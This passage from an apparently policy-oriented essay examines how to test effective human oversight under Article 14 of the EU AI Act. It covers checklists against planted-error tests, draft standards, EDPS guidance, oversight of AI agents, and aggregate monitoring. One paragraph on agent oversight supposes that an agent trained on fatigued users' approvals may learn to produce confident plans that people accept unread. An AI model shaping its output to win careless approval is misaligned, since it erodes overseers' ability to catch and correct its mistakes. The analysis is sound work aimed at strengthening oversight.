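Suppose a company uses software to read job applications and recommend which to reject, and a recruiter makes the final decision. The first, second and fourth checklist items below follow examples in the paper, and the tests are examples of what researchers could do instead.

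| What the recruiter must be able to do | Checklist item | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's limits | She has had adequate training | She predicts which of 50 applications the tool is likely to misjudge |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Someone has told her about it | She judges some applications without advice and similar ones with wrong advice |
| Override the tool | The screen has an override button | She receives wrong and right recommendations in random order |
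| Stop the tool | It has a stop button | The tool starts to reject everyone from one university |

The company could complete all four items in an afternoon. Suppose it also tests its recruiters on 200 old applications for which an expert panel has agreed on the right answers. The tool's recommendation is wrong in 40 of them, and the recruiters correct 12 of those (30%). They also override 16 of the 160 right recommendations (10%). If the tool is right 90% of the time in normal use, then at these rates the recruiters would correct 30 of its 100 errors in every 1,000 applications and add 90 new ones. Their review would raise the number of errors from 100 to 160, even though the company had completed the checklist.

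The test can also help the company improve. Suppose the company repeats it with recruiters who must record their own opinion before they see the recommendation, and they correct 24 of the 40 errors but wrongly override 8 of the 160 correct recommendations. At those rates, there would be 85 errors per 1,000 applications, fewer than with the tool alone.

With only 40 planted errors, the true share that the first group corrects could plausibly be anywhere between 18% and 45%. Even at 45%, the group would probably do more harm than good. The second group's small advantage over the tool might be luck, so the company would need a larger test to confirm it. As in other experiments, the recruiters may also be more alert than in their daily work.

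Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that such studies need expertise in psychology or a related field, that the results may not apply elsewhere, and that nobody knows how often to repeat them. A new version of the software or a new team might change the results. Small companies would find such studies especially hard to run. But a checklist could also grow indefinitely, because an auditor can always add items about the recruiter's skills or the maximum length of her shift. Without concrete standards, a company could justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

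The paper suggests using a checklist first and an experiment if the answers are unclear. That would miss the company in the example, whose answers were clear. It would be better for the provider to test the tool with typical recruiters before selling it, and for each customer to run a much shorter test with its own staff. If the provider has 200 customers and its study costs €40,000, that is €200 per customer.

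No test can solve every problem, because people don't always agree on the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the promised level, but one more interview for a woman would have made the rates equal, so a recruiter could reasonably see no unfairness. If the tool selected 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, she could no longer attribute the gap to chance, but she would still have to ask whether EU non-discrimination law allowed it.

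Researchers can measure whether a recruiter notices a gap between groups, but not always whether she is right to tolerate it. Critics who say that nobody can fully define effective oversight are right about such cases, but they are much less convincing when a tool rejects a qualified nurse because it misread her diploma.

### The missing standards

Technical standards are supposed to make Article 14 specific enough to test. Once the Commission has published a reference to a harmonised European standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

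The European standards bodies have been working on these documents for years. In December 2025, a non-binding guide to Article 14 from the Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), still referred to a single future standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. That project has since been split up, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from May, covers logging. The draft on human oversight followed in August as part 3 of the series, which the German standards body DIN published as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). According to DIN, the public could comment until 7 October 2026, and the committee must still settle the final text.

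The oversight draft has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. This is encouraging, since Laux and Ruschemeier had called empirical testing a possible "gold standard" but expected little enthusiasm for it because of the cost. They also want the standards to refer to the latest research, so that providers have to keep up with it. Other clauses in the draft cover how quickly an overseer must react, overload, and how reviewers of biometric matches stay independent of each other. How useful the testing clause is will depend on whether the adopted version sets a minimum result and on who carries out the test.

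Meanwhile, the EU institutions have guidance of their own. In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor followed its earlier briefing on the failures of oversight with the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The EDPS describes it as a self-assessment tool, not a formal test of compliance. Some items are conventional, such as training and written procedures. Others are stricter than anything expressly in Article 14:

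- a maximum workload per shift, with no other tasks during oversight
- authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal
- regular measurement of how many errors overseers detect and how often they override, with reports to management
- deliberate anomalies, with a record of how accurately and quickly overseers respond
- audits of a fixed share of decisions, for example 10%, including both positive and negative ones

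Several items on the checklist can only be ticked by an institution that runs tests, which makes the contrast between checklists and experiments less sharp. But the checklist sets no minimum result, so an institution whose overseers catch 5% of planted errors could tick the same box as one whose overseers catch 80%. The EDPS also warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly is not ready for use.

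### General-purpose AI and agents

Planted errors test human oversight well when the AI's output is a score or a recommendation. It is less clear how to test oversight of AI that writes a ten-page analysis or carries out a task in fifty steps.

In their policing paper, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Sam Relins and Daniel Birks argue that if reviewers have to redo an analysis to check it, police cannot both save time and properly review the AI's work. They therefore call the usual idea of a human in the loop "incoherent" for such tasks.

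The AI's explanations may not reflect how it reached its conclusion, so a reviewer who finds them convincing has learned little. Police also can't simply reserve careful review for important documents, because a document's importance may change. A routine incident summary becomes important when a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child is in danger. Relins and Birks recommend that police prefer narrow tools where possible and pause the operational use of general-purpose AI until suitable methods exist for evaluating it.

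The dilemma is real but overstated. Suppose officers need an hour to write each of 100 reports. If they spend ten minutes checking each AI draft against the sources it cites, and redo ten randomly chosen reports from scratch, they need about 27 hours instead of 100. They will catch many invented facts, and the ten redone reports will give them a rough idea of how often the AI leaves something out. They can't guarantee that the other 90 reports are complete. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the AI omits things, how much harm the omissions do, and how complete the officers' own reports used to be.

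AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction, leave even less time for review. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents gradually makes people worse at it. When an agent repeatedly asks for permission, its user starts to approve without reading. She also gets less practice at the task itself and becomes less able to spot mistakes. If developers then train the agent on her approvals as a sign of success, it may learn to produce confident, simple plans that tired people accept.

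Much of the evidence in Mitchell and colleagues' position paper is indirect. It comes from older research on automation, reports from programmers, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. None of this shows how quickly a professional overseer of agents would lose her skills. The training loop is a plausible risk, but they have not measured it.

They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. They also argue that better explanations would help but won't cure fatigue, and that if developers hope to align agents by training them on human approval, careless approval will spoil the training. The last reply is a good argument against relying on this method of alignment,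 but it doesn't show that every future system will need the same amount of supervision.

Mitchell and colleagues still think people can oversee agents if developers and employers design for it. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes for review together, instead of asking the user to approve forty small steps. It could also stop before consequential actions. Employers could require breaks, rotate staff, occasionally have them do the task without AI, and plant errors to see whether they notice.

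### Aggregate monitoring

Several of these remedies rely less on reviewing each output. Even if nobody can check everything an agent does, a person can still check samples, watch for unusual patterns and stop the system when something goes wrong.

Suppose an agent decides 10,000 benefit claims a month. A team examines 300 of them at random and finds 6 mistakes, or 2%. The true rate is then probably between 0.9% and 4.3%, which would mean 90 to 430 wrong decisions. This estimate is useful for deciding whether to keep using the agent, and the team could produce it in a few days. But the team has corrected only the 6 mistakes it found. The other wrongly treated claimants get help only if they appeal or the team traces the cause of the mistakes. Sampling also comes too late for irreversible actions, such as deleting records, so the agent would need fixed limits or a human approval step for those.

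Article 14 permits this kind of oversight for most systems. Under paragraph 3, the measures depend on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, and paragraph 4 does not require a person to approve each output. AESIA reads the article similarly, requiring a human presence at some point in the process. The draft standard from DIN has clauses on retrospective review, intervention after an alert, continuous monitoring, and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible.

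The law limits how far an organisation can replace individual review with aggregate monitoring. Under the AI Act, overseers must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to override or reverse the output "in any particular situation", so a team that could only watch a dashboard would probably not be enough. Two people must still confirm each biometric match, except where the law exempts the authorities. The GDPR is a bigger obstacle. If people examine only 300 of 10,000 claims, the other 9,700 decisions are solely automated, and Article 22 applies. The agency would need a law that authorises such decisions and protects the claimants, or one of the other exceptions. An organisation that moves to aggregate monitoring under the AI Act can therefore give people rights under the GDPR that they would not have had if an officer had genuinely reviewed each case. Those rights matter because people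 whom the sample misses can request an individual review.

The AI Act's high-risk rules can also apply to general-purpose AI, depending on how it is used. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties. But the employer may not realise this, and the regulator can't enforce those duties until it finds out about the use.

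### What would show that the duty works

Publishing override rates would at least expose a bank whose officers changed 3 of 50,000 recommendations. But a low rate can mean that the software is good, and publishing the rate gives banks a reason to manipulate it. Suppose a bank told its officers to override 5% of recommendations, and they picked these at random. If the software was right 90% of the time, then in every 1,000 recommendations the officers would correct 5 errors and add 45. Mitchell and colleagues warn about this effect for every measure of overseers' behaviour, and add that employers could misuse the data for surveillance.

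Tests with planted errors are more informative. The Dutch authority, the EDPS and Mitchell and colleagues all suggest them in some form, and AESIA lists a "forced error" among its measures for awareness. Banks could publish the override rate together with the share of planted errors their officers caught and the share of correct recommendations the officers rejected. The banks would have to remove the planted errors before they affected customers. Officers might still do worse with faults nobody had thought to plant, so a good result would be strong evidence only for familiar kinds of error.

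The remaining evidence has to come from enforcement. No authority can yet punish a breach of Article 14 or 26 in the loan case, because the duties don't apply until December 2027. After that, the reasons for enforcement decisions will matter more than their number. If an authority ordered a bank to suspend its scoring software because the officers caught only 4 of 50 planted errors, and a court upheld the order, "effective" would have a meaning that other banks could test themselves against. The evidence would be stronger still if banks with good test results also had fewer wrongful refusals. If authorities instead spend the first few years fining companies for missing training records, they will have shown only that they can enforce record-keeping duties.
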